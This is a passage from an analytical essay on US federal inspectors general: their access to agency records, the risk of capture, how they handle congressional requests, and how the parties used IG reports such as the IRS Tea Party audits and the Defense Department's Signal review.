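Critics argued that "all" allowed no exceptions. In *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, von Spakovsky and Seibler (2015) report that the FBI had since named at least ten more categories it might withhold, including medical records and information about sources. Light told the Senate that Congress had expected IGs to receive sensitive information and keep it secret themselves. He pointed to OLC's own 1989 opinion on open criminal cases, which would have had no purpose if IGs could not see such files.

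The critics had the better case on policy, because an auditor who needs a favourable ruling from the department being audited does not have independent access to its records. But the law was less clear than they claimed. Light himself quotes the 1978 Senate committee, which called the right to records a broad mandate "subject, of course, to the provisions of other statutes, such as the Privacy Act", and OLC could fairly read that phrase as a limit.

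Congress settled the matter by changing the statutory wording. A spending law for 2015 had already barred the department from using its funds to deny the IG timely access, but the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) found that wording insufficient. Congress passed a stricter version for 2016, and OLC accepted in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) that the department had to hand over the material for the rest of the fiscal year. That December, Congress passed a permanent rule for all IGs in the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*. An IG may see all of the agency's relevant records, whatever other laws provide, unless a statute expressly mentions the IG and limits access, so an agency's lawyers can no longer rely on a secrecy law that does not mention IGs. Grand jury material has its own procedure.

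### When the IG gets too close

Charles Edwards was acting IG of Homeland Security for nearly two years and wanted the permanent job. In April 2014, a ten-month Senate investigation led by Democrat Claire McCaskill and Republican Ron Johnson concluded that he had "jeopardized the independence" of the office. Federal News Network reported that the investigation found he had altered or delayed reports to accommodate senior department officials. Ten employees told investigators that his pursuit of the appointment appeared to threaten the office's independence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Homeland Security watchdog comes under fire in Senate* (2014). POGO's *Senate Subcommittee Slams Former Acting Homeland Security IG* quotes the Senate report's statement that staff thought his interest "went beyond proper ambition". The department's new secretary, Jeh Johnson, placed him on leave.

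An acting IG who wants the permanent post needs the administration's goodwill. David Williams, who had once been an acting IG, told the Partnership for Public Service that serving as acting IG can be the "kiss of death", because acting IGs look too tame for the permanent job if they are cautious and too divisive if they are aggressive. Two others, Rickey Hass at Energy and Kathleen Tighe at Education, said that acting IGs could be just as effective as permanent ones, which may well be true of those who do not want the permanent job.

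Capture is hard to see from outside. One congressional staff member told Johnson and colleagues that capture is difficult to distinguish from incompetence, since either could produce a weak report. In Edwards's case, the evidence included testimony from his own employees, who were in a position to know how he handled reports. Congress is unlikely to discover that an IG has been captured if the IG's staff keep quiet.

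The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a group that campaigns for stronger IGs, thinks that even ordinary contact with management carries some of this risk. *Independence of Inspectors General is Essential*, POGO's response to the Partnership's study, used the phrase "close entanglement" for the regular meetings that some IGs had described. It also said that some IGs had mistreated employees and blocked investigations to protect their agencies, leaving whistleblowers afraid to approach them. POGO did not want IGs to cut themselves off, however. The article also quotes Robert Shea of Grant Thornton, who warned that IGs who try too hard to please may compromise themselves, while those who keep too much distance "may find themselves locked out".

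The cases give each side some support. Regular meetings are weak evidence of capture, because five of the six IGs in the 2014 study held them, including at least one whose agency was at odds with the office. Investigators faulted Edwards for changing and delaying reports. But friendly relations do not guarantee access. The FBI began withholding records from an IG's office that it had previously supplied without objection, and Congress had to pass legislation to settle the question. Personal trust probably matters more for information that the law cannot compel, such as an employee's unprompted warning. Elkins told the House committee that years of broken assurances at the EPA had damaged trust so badly that "I don't know what I don't know".

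### A toy model of candour and disclosure

A small model with invented numbers shows how the duty to Congress could reduce the number of problems an agency fixes, and when it would not. Let *s* be the share of the IG's findings that officials expect to reach Congress, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The agency has 80 problems. The IG can find 20 of them unaided. Officials will volunteer the other 60 if they expect nothing to reach Congress, but they volunteer fewer as *s* rises, so the IG learns of 60(1 − *s*) this way. Pressure from Congress makes the agency more likely to act, so it fixes a fraction 0.4 + 0.5*s* of whatever the IG finds. The number fixed is then

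(20 + 60(1 − *s*)) × (0.4 + 0.5*s*) = 32 + 16*s* − 30*s*².

With no disclosure, the IG learns of all 80 problems and the agency fixes 40 per cent of them, or 32. With full disclosure, the IG learns of only 20 problems and the agency fixes 90 per cent of them, or 18. The number fixed is highest, at about 34, when *s* is near 0.27.

Now suppose that the IG has better access to records and can find 60 problems unaided, leaving only 20 for officials to volunteer. The number fixed then keeps rising with disclosure, reaching 54 at full disclosure. For the last row of the table, suppose that the IG again finds 20 problems unaided, but that fair treatment and advance notice have halved the effect of disclosure on officials' willingness to talk. Officials then volunteer 60(1 − 0.5*s*) problems.

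| Problems fixed when officials expect this share of findings to reach Congress | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG finds 20 unaided | 32 | 34 | 33 | 27 | 18 |
| IG finds 60 unaided | 32 | 39 | 46 | 50 | 54 |
| IG finds 20 unaided, officials less afraid | 32 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 45 |

Guaranteed access therefore eases the dilemma. At these repair rates, full disclosure is best whenever the IG can find at least 52 of the 80 problems without help. The 2016 Act helps the IG find more problems unaided, but only those that leave a trace in the agency's records. For the rest, the practices that make officials less afraid can have much of the same effect.

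The model does not justify keeping 73 per cent of an IG's findings from Congress. The law requires IGs to report serious problems whatever the effect on candour, and Congress can use the information to rewrite a statute or cut a budget as well as to get faults repaired. The model also counts every problem equally, but a secretary's own misconduct matters more than a clerk's error, and the secretary is unlikely to volunteer it at any value of *s*.

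In *Common Agency*, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1986) analysed an agent whom several principals try to influence separately. They showed that principals who do not coordinate can end up with a worse result than if they had acted together. An IG may be in this agent's position when the agency head rewards discretion and Congress rewards disclosure, although neither pays the IG for results the way the principals in the theory pay their agent.

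Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) examines a problem similar to the IG's, that of company directors who both advise a chief executive and monitor him. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice but also closer monitoring, so he may hide things from a tough board. In some conditions, shareholders do better with a friendlier one. Congress cannot easily copy that solution, because it created IGs on the assumption that managers do not always report their own failings. It can instead make IGs less dependent on what managers choose to reveal, as it tried to do in 2016.

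## What Congress asks of inspectors general and how they respond

An agency has one head or board, but Congress has 535 voting members in two chambers, who belong to rival parties and sit on committees with different interests. Several of them may ask an IG about the same programme, each hoping for a different answer.

### Who can ask for what

Johnson and colleagues describe three types of committee that deal with IGs in each chamber. Authorising committees are responsible for particular agencies and programmes, oversight committees oversee all the OIGs, and appropriations committees decide how much money agencies and their OIGs receive. Each committee has a chair from the majority party and a ranking member, who is the senior member from the minority party. Individual members also send their own requests.

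An IG must carry out any audit that a statute requires. A letter from a member of Congress is only a request, because the Inspector General Act lets IGs make the investigations that are, in their judgment, "necessary or desirable". A committee can subpoena documents or testimony, but it cannot use a subpoena to order an audit.

Each office sets its own rules within these limits. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Congressional and Media Protocols* (2018), for example, describe that office's practice but do not bind it.

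| Who asks | What they want | How the EPA's OIG responds |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, by statute or in a committee report | An audit | Does it, ahead of other requests |
| Any member or committee | An audit, evaluation or investigation | Considers a written request and may decline it |
| The chair of a committee or subcommittee | Testimony | Considers a written request; the IG chooses the witness |
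| A committee | Unpublished OIG records | Releases them unless the law protects them |
| A single member | Unpublished OIG records | Applies the Freedom of Information Act, as it would for a member of the public |
| Majority or minority staff, before a hearing | Documents or a conversation | Gives both sides the same documents; talks to them together or separately, as they have agreed |

The web version of the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Congressional and Media Protocols*, updated in January 2026, still requires written requests and gives priority to mandated work. A member who acts alone therefore has little power over the office. The Congressional Research Service notes that every member is entitled to receive, on request, any document in which an IG recommends corrective action.

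### What IGs and congressional staff said in 2014

The six offices that Johnson and colleagues studied each received from a few dozen to several hundred congressional requests a year, depending on the agency's size and responsibilities. OIG staff thought some requests were political and others passed on constituents' complaints. They believed members sometimes wanted "cover" for a decision that affected a district or a group of voters. For example, a member might want an audit to recommend closing a local office so that the IG takes the blame.

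Interviewees in two offices believed that Congress used budgets to reward OIGs it liked and punish those it did not. The study gives no example of a punitive cut, but an IG who expects one may still be careful. Members of Congress had publicly criticised two of the offices in the study, one of them for missing what a member considered a serious mistake by the agency. Both offices worked hard to repair the relationship. An interviewee at another office said that "conflicts with Congress are avoided."

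The same IGs were willing to argue with their agencies. That difference should worry anyone who wants IGs to be independent of both the agency head and Congress, and Congress did little to correct it. When congressional staff first met the three presidentially appointed IGs, they stressed independence from the agency and a non-political role but paid little attention to independence from Congress. The three IGs appointed by their agencies had no such meetings.

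The two congressional staff members in the study agreed with the IGs that Congress worried mainly about IGs who were too close to their agencies, though two people cannot speak for Congress. One doubted that members and their staff fully understood an IG's job, and said that members of oversight committees in particular may mistake IGs for "partners".

Laguarda (2021) argues in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* that an IG's core mission is to assist congressional oversight. He objects when IGs join their agencies in enforcing rules against the public, because this ties them to the people they oversee and makes them less useful to Congress. He is much less concerned that an IG might become too useful to Congress.

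Light credited the barbed-wire comparison to an unnamed IG, but Laguarda attributes it to Sherman Funk, who was IG at the Commerce and State departments. Funk also told a House subcommittee that Congress tended to see IGs as "patsies" who sold out to management, while managers saw them as "finks" who leaked to Congress every day.

### Handling a loaded request

IGs seldom refuse Congress outright, and the offices in the 2014 study said they found some way to respond to almost every request. They usually began by talking to the member's staff to learn why the member was asking, and explained what the office had the authority and money to do.

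Many OIGs then asked for a formal letter. A member who signs a letter has to commit to a precise question that the other party may later read. Some OIGs help write the letter, which can turn a leading question into one that auditors can answer. But an OIG that helps draft a request may later present something it partly chose itself as Congress's wish.

On sensitive matters, some offices want several committee members to sign a request letter that does not come from the chair or ranking member. The extra signatures show support beyond one legislator. They are most persuasive when they come from both parties, because ten signatures from one party may only show that it has organised a campaign.

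An IG can also widen a narrow question. Suppose a member asks whether one official, appointed by a president of the other party, took improper trips at public expense. The IG could audit the travel of all senior officials over six years, under presidents of both parties. The member still gets an answer about the official, and readers can see whether the conduct was unusual. But a wider audit takes longer, and the answer to the original question may be harder to find in the report.

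The Defense Department's OIG avoided that problem in 2025 by publishing two reports. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had shared details of imminent strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and the group included a journalist. The chairman and ranking member of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the OIG to review his use of the app. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use of a Commercially Available Messaging Application* (2025) examined Hegseth's conduct. According to DefenseScoop, a second report summarised the office's earlier work on related problems, and a spokesperson said that the two reports together answered the senators' request. News From The States reports that the first made no recommendations on Signal because the OIG considered the record-keeping problem department-wide.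 The OIG still found that Hegseth had broken the department's policy.

When a member of Congress wants a result quickly, an IG can point to the government auditing standards, often called the Yellow Book, which set out what evidence an audit needs. Congress can't easily dismiss this argument, because the standards come from its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). One IG told Johnson and colleagues that the time and process a proper study requires are a critical part of independence.

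Finally, an IG can decline a request. One IG said the office tells people who make inappropriate requests that pursuing them "would put us at risk". The EPA's OIG considers whether a request falls outside its jurisdiction, duplicates other work or needs more staff than it has. Its criteria rightly leave out political motive, because a member who wants to embarrass an opponent may still have found a real problem.

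### Brian Miller's case for saying no

Brian Miller, the General Services Administration's IG from 2005 to 2014 (Miller, 2015, *Statement of the Honorable Brian D. Miller*), argued for refusing some congressional requests more strongly than most. In a 2018 opinion article quoted in Huppee's *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, he wrote that IGs must be independent of Congress as well as of their agencies, and that saying no to Congress is sometimes the hardest part of the job. For example, he argued that a member of Congress cannot get around executive privilege by having an IG fetch the privileged information.

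The Act entitles Congress to learn what an IG finds, but it does not let a member choose the IG's targets or conclusions. Miller identified this limit, which the congressional staff in the 2014 study had largely overlooked. An IG who takes orders from a committee gives Congress less reliable information, since the agency and the other party have good reason to distrust it.

His argument, though, covers only some requests. An IG can refuse to open an audit, to speed one up or to hand over a privileged file. But an IG who has found a serious problem has a legal duty to report it, even if the member of Congress asking about it is unwelcome.

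Miller's later career also suggests some sympathy with the executive branch. By 2020 he was a senior associate counsel in the White House Counsel's Office, and President Trump had chosen him as the special IG for pandemic relief. The New York City Bar Association (2020) called it highly unusual to pick an IG who had represented the president's interests. But Miller had also received help from Congress as an IG. The Hill cites his investigation of corrupt practices at the General Services Administration as a case in which Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, protected a watchdog from political influence.

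### Whether IGs' work follows congressional attention

If IGs found it hard to say no to Congress, the subjects they audit might follow its interests. *Unelected Oversight* (Drolc, 2020), a political science dissertation, provides some evidence. Drolc collected OIG reports and measured how varied each office's subjects were. Offices covered a greater variety when they had larger budgets and when the signals from their political environment became more diverse. These signals included the range of subjects at congressional hearings and the distance between the president's policy views and those of Congress.

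These results fit the idea that IGs follow Congress, but they do not establish it. Suppose hearings about an agency expand from procurement and hiring to include computer security and travel, while over the same period the IG's audits go from two subjects to four by adding grants and building safety. Both have become more varied, but the IG has not taken up the committees' new subjects. Even where the subjects match, the hearing and the audit may both be reactions to the same scandal. A stronger test would match hearings and audits by subject and check which came first.

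Drolc found clearer signs that Congress steers GAO, which works for Congress. After studying all of GAO's reports from 1974 to 2018, Drolc concluded that Congress directs its work partly towards technical agencies, where members need expert information, and partly according to members' political concerns about particular agencies and the president.

IGs also get information from sources independent of Congress. In 2013 and 2014, GAO reported scheduling problems at veterans' hospitals in work requested by congressional Republicans. According to Drolc, the problems became widely known only after a nurse reported them to the Department of Veterans Affairs' IG, who then published an audit.

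### One audit from request to publication

Once an IG accepts a request, the main difficulty is deciding what to tell Congress before the work is finished. In a hypothetical case, the chair of a House subcommittee asks the EPA's OIG whether one of the agency's regional offices responded too slowly to reports of contaminated drinking water. The stages below follow the EPA OIG's protocols, but the length of the audit is made up.

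| Time | Stage | What the subcommittee learns | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The chair sends a written request | Nothing yet | Possibly that Congress is interested |
| Within 10 business days | The OIG acknowledges it | That the OIG has the request | Nothing more |
| Month 2 | The OIG accepts | The decision, and perhaps the scope and expected finishing date | That an audit is starting |
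| Months 2–4 | Preliminary research | Scope, methods and timing, if it asks | What data the auditors want |
| Months 4–9 | Fieldwork | The same | What records and explanations the auditors want |
| Month 10 | Auditors discuss tentative results with officials | No findings | The tentative findings |
| Month 11 | The OIG sends out a draft for comment | No findings | The full draft |
| Month 13 | The OIG publishes the final report | The full report | The full report, at the same time |
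| Month 14 | Briefing or hearing | Answers to questions about the report | What the IG tells Congress in public |

The agency therefore knows the likely findings three months before the subcommittee does. This is hard to reconcile with a law that requires the IG to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed". All six offices in the 2014 study showed reports to the agency first, though two regularly sent Congress timetables or monthly updates. One congressional staff member acknowledged that an IG cannot report every day, but thought something had gone wrong if a committee first heard of a major issue from a written report.

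The delay protects the people under audit by giving them time to correct errors in the draft. If the subcommittee heard in month 10 that a manager had ignored warnings, a member could announce it before the manager had replied, and a later correction might get little attention. But the delay also gives the agency three months to prepare its defence, while Congress may vote on the agency's budget without knowing what the auditors have found.

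Some of this conflict disappears if the IG reports a danger before deciding who is to blame. Suppose that in month 6 the auditors find test results showing that one town's water is unsafe. The EPA OIG's protocols call for immediately referring imminent and substantial harm to officials who can act on it. The office can also issue a management alert, a short report that may include only a summary of officials' spoken comments. If the problem is serious enough, the IG can also alert Congress through a seven-day letter. The IG can wait to decide whether the regional manager was negligent until the manager has responded.

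That still leaves findings that are important but not urgent, such as evidence that the whole programme is failing. One interviewee in the 2014 study said the OIG sometimes shared findings with Congress before it had worked out its recommendations, though auditors would normally have discussed the findings with the agency by then. This seems a reasonable compromise if the agency has had time to point out errors, although it gives up some of the protection that a formal reply provides.

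IGs and agency leaders deal with Congress separately. A senior official at one of the strained agencies was concerned that Congress made requests of the OIG that the agency never saw.

Committees can also press for updates on unfinished work by threatening to change the law. In July 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) told CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating body, to provide "timely, accurate and detailed updates" on its investigations of alleged misconduct in IG offices. GAO had found faults in how CIGIE handled these cases, and the committee was considering whether to change or remove CIGIE's duty to investigate them.

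### What support from both parties adds

Congress can also help IGs by putting pressure on agencies that IGs cannot apply themselves. Two IGs in the 2014 study told congressional contacts that their agencies were slow to respond, and Congress put language in a spending bill encouraging the agencies to do better. In another case, a member held up legislation for an agency until it became more responsive to its IG.

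In Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, Jack Goldsmith argues that such support matters most when it comes from both parties, and he compares two heads of the Defense Department's OIG. Steven Stebbins, a career official, was acting IG during the Signal inquiry. The request from the committee's two leaders was dated 26 March 2025 (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement in July. The OIG published its findings on 4 December, just over eight months after the request (McBrien, 2025, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth's Signal Use*).

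Goldsmith was surprised that Hegseth, who had promised to overhaul a "weaponized" IG process, let the inquiry finish. He suggests this was because the episode was a serious embarrassment that was hard to defend, and because Stebbins was acting on a clear request from both parties. If Hegseth had stopped the inquiry, he would have had to explain himself to a Republican chairman as well as to Democrats.

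The Senate then confirmed Platte Moring as IG. He froze his staff's proposal to evaluate military targeting in strikes on boats suspected of smuggling cocaine, even though confirmation should have put him in a stronger position than an acting IG. According to Goldsmith, The New York Times reported that Moring wanted to consult the department's leaders first and feared that the review "could become highly political". Goldsmith notes that Moring had been a political appointee in Trump's first term and did not appear to be under pressure from both parties to examine the strikes.

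The comparison supports Goldsmith's view but cannot isolate the effect of the senators' letter, because the two men had different backgrounds and the Signal messages were already public when Stebbins began. In *Signalgate IG Report is Heartening and Troubling*, Greenblatt (2025), a former IG, instead credits the courage of the OIG's staff. Both explanations may be right, since a bipartisan request makes an inquiry harder to stop but does not make anyone write a critical report.

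Goldsmith also describes a case that fits his argument less well. Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, investigated an advertising campaign run by Secretary Kristi Noem and told Congress that her team had "systematically obstructed" his office. Goldsmith mentions no bipartisan request for the investigation. He suggests that it may have succeeded because the White House wanted Noem out, in which case Cuffari's protection came from the White House rather than from a bipartisan request.

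Support from only one party helps IGs less, especially if that party is in the minority. In August 2025 the House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to 24 agencies urging them to cooperate with their IGs and warning that delays in access to information could leave fraud and waste unchecked. The Democrats could publicise the problem, but without Republican votes they could not subpoena an agency that ignored them.

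## How members of Congress use reports against their opponents

An IG decides what an audit covers and what goes into the report, but has little influence over what members of Congress do with it. Members quote IG reports in press releases, hearings and election campaigns, usually against the other party, and often leave out the parts that weaken their case.

### From request to hearing

How members can use a report depends partly on which question the auditors set out to answer. Auditors could fairly ask whether the tax agency mistreated conservative groups or whether it treated all political groups alike, but if they ask the first question, they may never collect the records they would need to answer the second.

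| Stage | Who controls it | What the IG can do |
|---|---|---|
| A member asks a question | The member | Suggest a broader question, or decline |
| The IG sets the scope | The IG | Choose the period, the records and the groups to compare |
| Members, officials or journalists summarise or leak the findings | Whoever speaks first | State the report's limits prominently and correct errors in public |
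| A committee holds a hearing | The chair, who picks the date and most of the witnesses | Explain the findings under oath |
| The agency prepares for the next audit | The agency's managers | Report what went well, and separate mistakes from misconduct |

The IG has real control only over a report's scope and text, and even the scope depends partly on what the agency tells the auditors.

The effect on the agency is the hardest to observe. In a 2026 essay, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that overseers who dwell on failures and broken procedures make officials cautious, even where a sensible risk would serve the public better. Balutis and Upson, former officials from opposite political sides, discuss the same problem in *Independence, accountability and the Office of Inspector General*. Upson writes that the executive branch too often regards IGs as "insider threats" who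 supply material for sensational hearings. Both are opinion pieces that don't measure the effect, but an official who has watched a colleague face a hostile committee has an obvious reason to avoid risks.

### The tax agency and the Tea Party

In 2010 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began setting aside applications for tax-exempt status from groups that might be campaigning in elections. Charities may not campaign at all, and "social welfare" organisations may do so only if it is not their main activity. Staff in Cincinnati looked for these applications by searching for names including "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12", all common among conservative opponents of President Obama.

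Some of the groups complained of long delays and intrusive questions. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to J. Russell George, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), on 28 June 2012. BuzzFeed News' *Rep. Issa Aware Of IRS Investigation Since Last July* (2013) reports that George replied two weeks later that his auditors had begun work after meeting the committee's staff. The committee later announced that it had requested the report. But George testified that the IRS had given him a list of its search terms on 17 May 2012, when he was already planning the audit, so Issa's letter cannot have started the audit.

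It is also unclear whether Issa narrowed the audit. In June 2013 George's spokeswoman told reporters that Issa had asked for a review limited to Tea Party groups. Republicans denied this, and one pointed out that George could examine whatever he liked (The Hill, *House Republicans deny asking Treasury IG to limit IRS audit*). George told Congress that the spokeswoman "misspoke" and that his only meeting with Issa took place after the audit. However, Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in a letter that Issa's staff had discussed the scope with George's staff without inviting Democrats (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Cummings Asks Issa to Recall IG for Testimony at Upcoming IRS Hearing*, 2013).

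The IRS had at least as much influence over the audit as Issa. It told the auditors which search terms it had used to pick out political groups, and they built the audit around those terms. They saw other names on the IRS's "Be On the Look Out" lists, but understood that staff used them for different purposes, such as finding fraud. The auditors acknowledged in a footnote that they had not examined those names.

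### What the 2013 audit found

In a report published on 14 May, TIGTA (2013) concluded that the IRS had used "inappropriate criteria" by selecting groups for their names or policy positions instead of their activities. The criteria had stayed in place for more than 18 months. By the end of May 2012, the IRS had set aside 298 applications, about a third of them from groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names.

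The specialists handling the applications stopped work for 13 months while they waited for advice from Washington. By December 2012, the IRS had approved 108 of the 296 applications with complete files and denied none. Applicants had withdrawn 28, and the other 160 had been open for 206 to 1,138 days. The IRS had also sent unnecessary questions, such as requests for lists of donors, to 98 of the 170 groups it asked for more information.

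But the auditors agreed that 69 per cent of the 296 cases showed signs of significant campaigning, so the IRS had reason to look at most of these groups more closely. From samples of other applications, TIGTA estimated that the IRS had missed about 185 that it should have set aside. IRS officials all told the auditors that nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria.

George had not compared conservative groups with liberal ones. In a letter to Senator Carl Levin the next year, TIGTA (2014) explained that the report used neither word because the auditors could not classify groups objectively enough to meet auditing standards. This kept George out of an argument over labels, but it also meant that he could not answer the question that interested both parties most.

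### How each party used it

The IRS had read George's draft and broke the news itself four days before publication. On 10 May, Lois Lerner, the official in charge of tax-exempt organisations, arranged for someone at a lawyers' conference to ask her about the subject, and in her answer she apologised for the use of names such as "Tea Party". George later complained that the public story that the IRS had targeted conservatives came from her remarks, not his conclusions.

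The week the report came out, Issa said that he "knew what was approximately in it" when he made the allegations a year before. The committee's announcement, *IRS Political Targeting Report Released, Issa, Jordan To Announce Hearing Soon* (2013), described the report as being about "targeting of organizations for their political beliefs". George had shown that the IRS selected groups by name and policy position, but not why it did so. According to Cummings, Issa also accused the IRS of targeting the president's enemies. Other Republicans spoke of a White House enemies list. Representative Charles Boustany, who led a separate Republican inquiry, was more careful. He told The Hill in June that "We haven't proved political motivation", though he thought there was reason for concern.

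Democrats attacked George for what he had left out. In *Preliminary IRS Investigation Update* (Levin 2013), Representative Sander Levin, the senior Democrat on the House Ways and Means Committee and Carl Levin's brother, revealed that the lists also contained the word "Progressives". George replied two days later in a letter (TIGTA 2013), which stated that the "Progressives" entry was in a historical section of the lists and that the auditors had found no evidence that the IRS used it to pick out political groups. Only six of 20 applicants with "progress" or "progressive" in their names had gone to the specialists, compared with all those with the Tea Party terms.

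The next day the Republican majority on Levin's committee published *IG and Committee Investigation Confirm Progressive Groups Were Not Targeted* (House Ways and Means Committee 2013). The comparison favoured the Republicans, but it was rough because a group's name does not show how much it campaigned, and the figure for the Tea Party terms came from samples of social welfare groups. George also sent his letter before he had seen all the evidence. On 9 July the IRS gave him two documents from 2010 that linked "Progressive" to political activity, and TIGTA (2013) told Levin that the IRS had failed to provide them during the audit.

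Both parties questioned George on 18 July, at the hearing published as *The IRS's Systematic Delay and Scrutiny of Tea Party Applications* (House Oversight Committee 2013). Cummings accused him of hiding a review in which his head of investigations had searched 5,500 IRS emails. The investigator found no sign of a political motive and concluded that staff had set the applications aside because they did not know how to process them. George replied that he had told Congress in May that he had no evidence of political motivation. He had said so, but the email review was stronger evidence than the interviews he had reported, and an earlier draft of the report had mentioned the investigators' help. The omission made it easier for Republicans to suggest a political plot.

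Testimony from another witness, Elizabeth Hofacre, supported the Republicans' argument. Hofacre, who handled the Tea Party applications in Cincinnati in 2010, said that when colleagues sent her applications from liberal groups, she returned them to the general pile because her instructions covered only the Tea Party.

The hearing also showed how rules on confidential tax information can favour the majority. The chairman of the Ways and Means Committee decides who else in the House may see this information, and he had authorised George to give it to Republican staff. George showed them the full lists in early June but had no permission to share the lists directly with the committee's Democrats. In the Senate, staff from both parties received the lists. George could ask for a wider authorisation, but he risked dismissal or prosecution if he released the information without one.

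### What the follow-up found in 2017

George promised a second audit at a hearing in July 2013, but a Justice Department investigation delayed most of the interviews until late 2015. This time he asked staff from both parties on several committees which search terms to examine. The auditors chose 17 terms from 259 that the IRS might have used between 2004 and 2013, and the staff had suggested 11 of those 17. TIGTA published the results in *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017).

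| | 2013 audit | 2017 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms | "Tea Party" and related terms | 17 others, including "Progressive", "Occupy", "Border Patrol" and "We the People" |
| Applications analysed | 296 | 146 |
| Groups that received unnecessary questions | 98 | 23 |
| Delays | 129 still open after more than a year | 66 took more than a year |
| Recommendations | 9 | None, because the IRS had stopped using the lists |

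The follow-up confirmed that the IRS had used other political terms, and that some liberal groups had also waited for years. Of 14 groups that the IRS thought might be successors to ACORN, a network of left-leaning community organisations, eight waited more than a year. But 53 of the 61 applications under "Progressive" took less than a year. The auditors could confirm in only 83 of the 146 cases that the IRS had used the search terms to handle the application. Because records were missing and memories had faded, they did not rule on whether any of the 17 terms was appropriate.

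Each side again used the audit to support its own view. KPBS (2017) reported that Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who had helped request the audit, said it showed that claims of a partisan attack on the right were "just not true". *Cummings Issues Statement on Latest Inspector General Report on IRS Review* (House Oversight Committee Democrats 2017) stated that George had concluded that the IRS singled out progressive groups, although he had been careful not to say so. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the audit "confirmed the depths of tea party targeting".

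The best evidence on the balance between conservative and liberal groups came from other sources. In July 2012 the IRS had, for its own use, classified 199 social welfare groups by their names, judging about three quarters to be conservative and fewer than ten to be liberal. A bipartisan Senate Finance Committee investigation also found in 2015 that most of the groups set aside were conservative, some were left-leaning, and poor management had harmed both. These figures do not prove bias, since more conservative groups may have applied, but they make it hard to argue that the IRS treated the two sides alike. There is much less evidence that the White House was responsible.

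Even the Finance Committee's senators disagreed about what their joint findings meant. In the *Additional Views of Senator Hatch Prepared by Republican Staff* (Senate Finance Committee), Republicans wrote that the IRS had treated conservative groups in a "wholly different" way from others, and that this affirmed George's 2013 conclusion, although George had not made that comparison.

### The Clinton and Trump investigations

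In January 2017 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's IG, began reviewing how the FBI and the department had investigated Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server when she was secretary of state. Committee chairs and ranking members from both parties had asked for a review. On 14 June 2018 he published a report of more than 500 pages, in which he tried to answer directly whether bias had affected the investigation.

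Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had directly affected the specific investigative decisions he examined. In August 2016, a colleague had texted Peter Strzok, a senior agent on the case, to ask for reassurance that Donald Trump would not become president, and Strzok had replied "We'll stop it." That autumn, Strzok gave the FBI's investigation of Trump's campaign and Russia priority over a newly discovered set of Clinton emails. Horowitz, however, did not have confidence that this decision was free from bias.

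He also criticised James Comey, the FBI director, for two decisions that probably hurt Clinton. In July 2016 Comey announced his conclusions about her conduct without first telling his superiors what he would say. Eleven days before the election, he told Congress that the FBI had found more emails.

Republicans quoted Strzok's texts, while Democrats quoted the finding on bias and argued that the FBI had helped Trump win. Trump said that the report "totally exonerates me" and that there had been no collusion with Russia. The following week, Horowitz told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had not looked into collusion.

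His second report, published on 9 December 2019, dealt with the Russia investigation itself. He concluded that the FBI had enough information to open it under the department's low threshold, and again found no documentary or testimonial evidence that bias had influenced that decision. But he identified at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to a secret court to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about Page's past dealings with the Central Intelligence Agency. The agents involved did not explain the errors to Horowitz's satisfaction.

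Democrats said the report disproved the theory that the FBI had plotted against Trump, while Republicans said it proved the FBI had abused its powers. Attorney General William Barr, who supervised Horowitz, publicly rejected the finding that the FBI had sufficient grounds to open the investigation. Comey claimed vindication, but two days after publication Horowitz told the Senate Judiciary Committee that his findings didn't "vindicate anybody who touched this".

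Much of the argument was about Horowitz's phrase "documentary or testimonial evidence". He had found no document or witness showing that bias influenced a decision, which is a weaker claim than the one many Democrats took from it, that bias played no part. Many Republicans treated the errors as proof of bias, although carelessness could also explain them. At a second Senate hearing, Horowitz said he had not concluded that the wiretap applications were free from bias.

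### The Signal report

The Defense Department OIG's December 2025 report on Pete Hegseth's use of Signal also became the subject of a partisan dispute, despite its bipartisan origins. Hegseth called it a "total exoneration". The OIG partly supported him by accepting that a secretary of defense has the authority to declassify information. But it also found that he had breached policy and that sending the timing of strikes over Signal could have endangered the pilots.

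Members of both parties had requested the report, but they interpreted its findings differently. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman who had joined the request, said Hegseth had acted within his authority, while Democrats emphasised the danger to the pilots. Hegseth stayed in office after the report came out.

### When one party holds power and when it is divided

Democrats took control of Congress in January 2007, while George W. Bush was still president. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, quoted in Government Executive's *Inspectors general gain prominence with new Congress*, attributed a "reinvigoration" of IGs partly to this change, because more people in Congress wanted to hear from them. Earl Devaney, the Interior Department's IG, noticed much more interest in oversight hearings. George Miller, the new Democratic chairman of the House education committee, asked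 the Education Department's IG to investigate conflicts of interest involving officials and the student loan industry, and the IG opened an inquiry.

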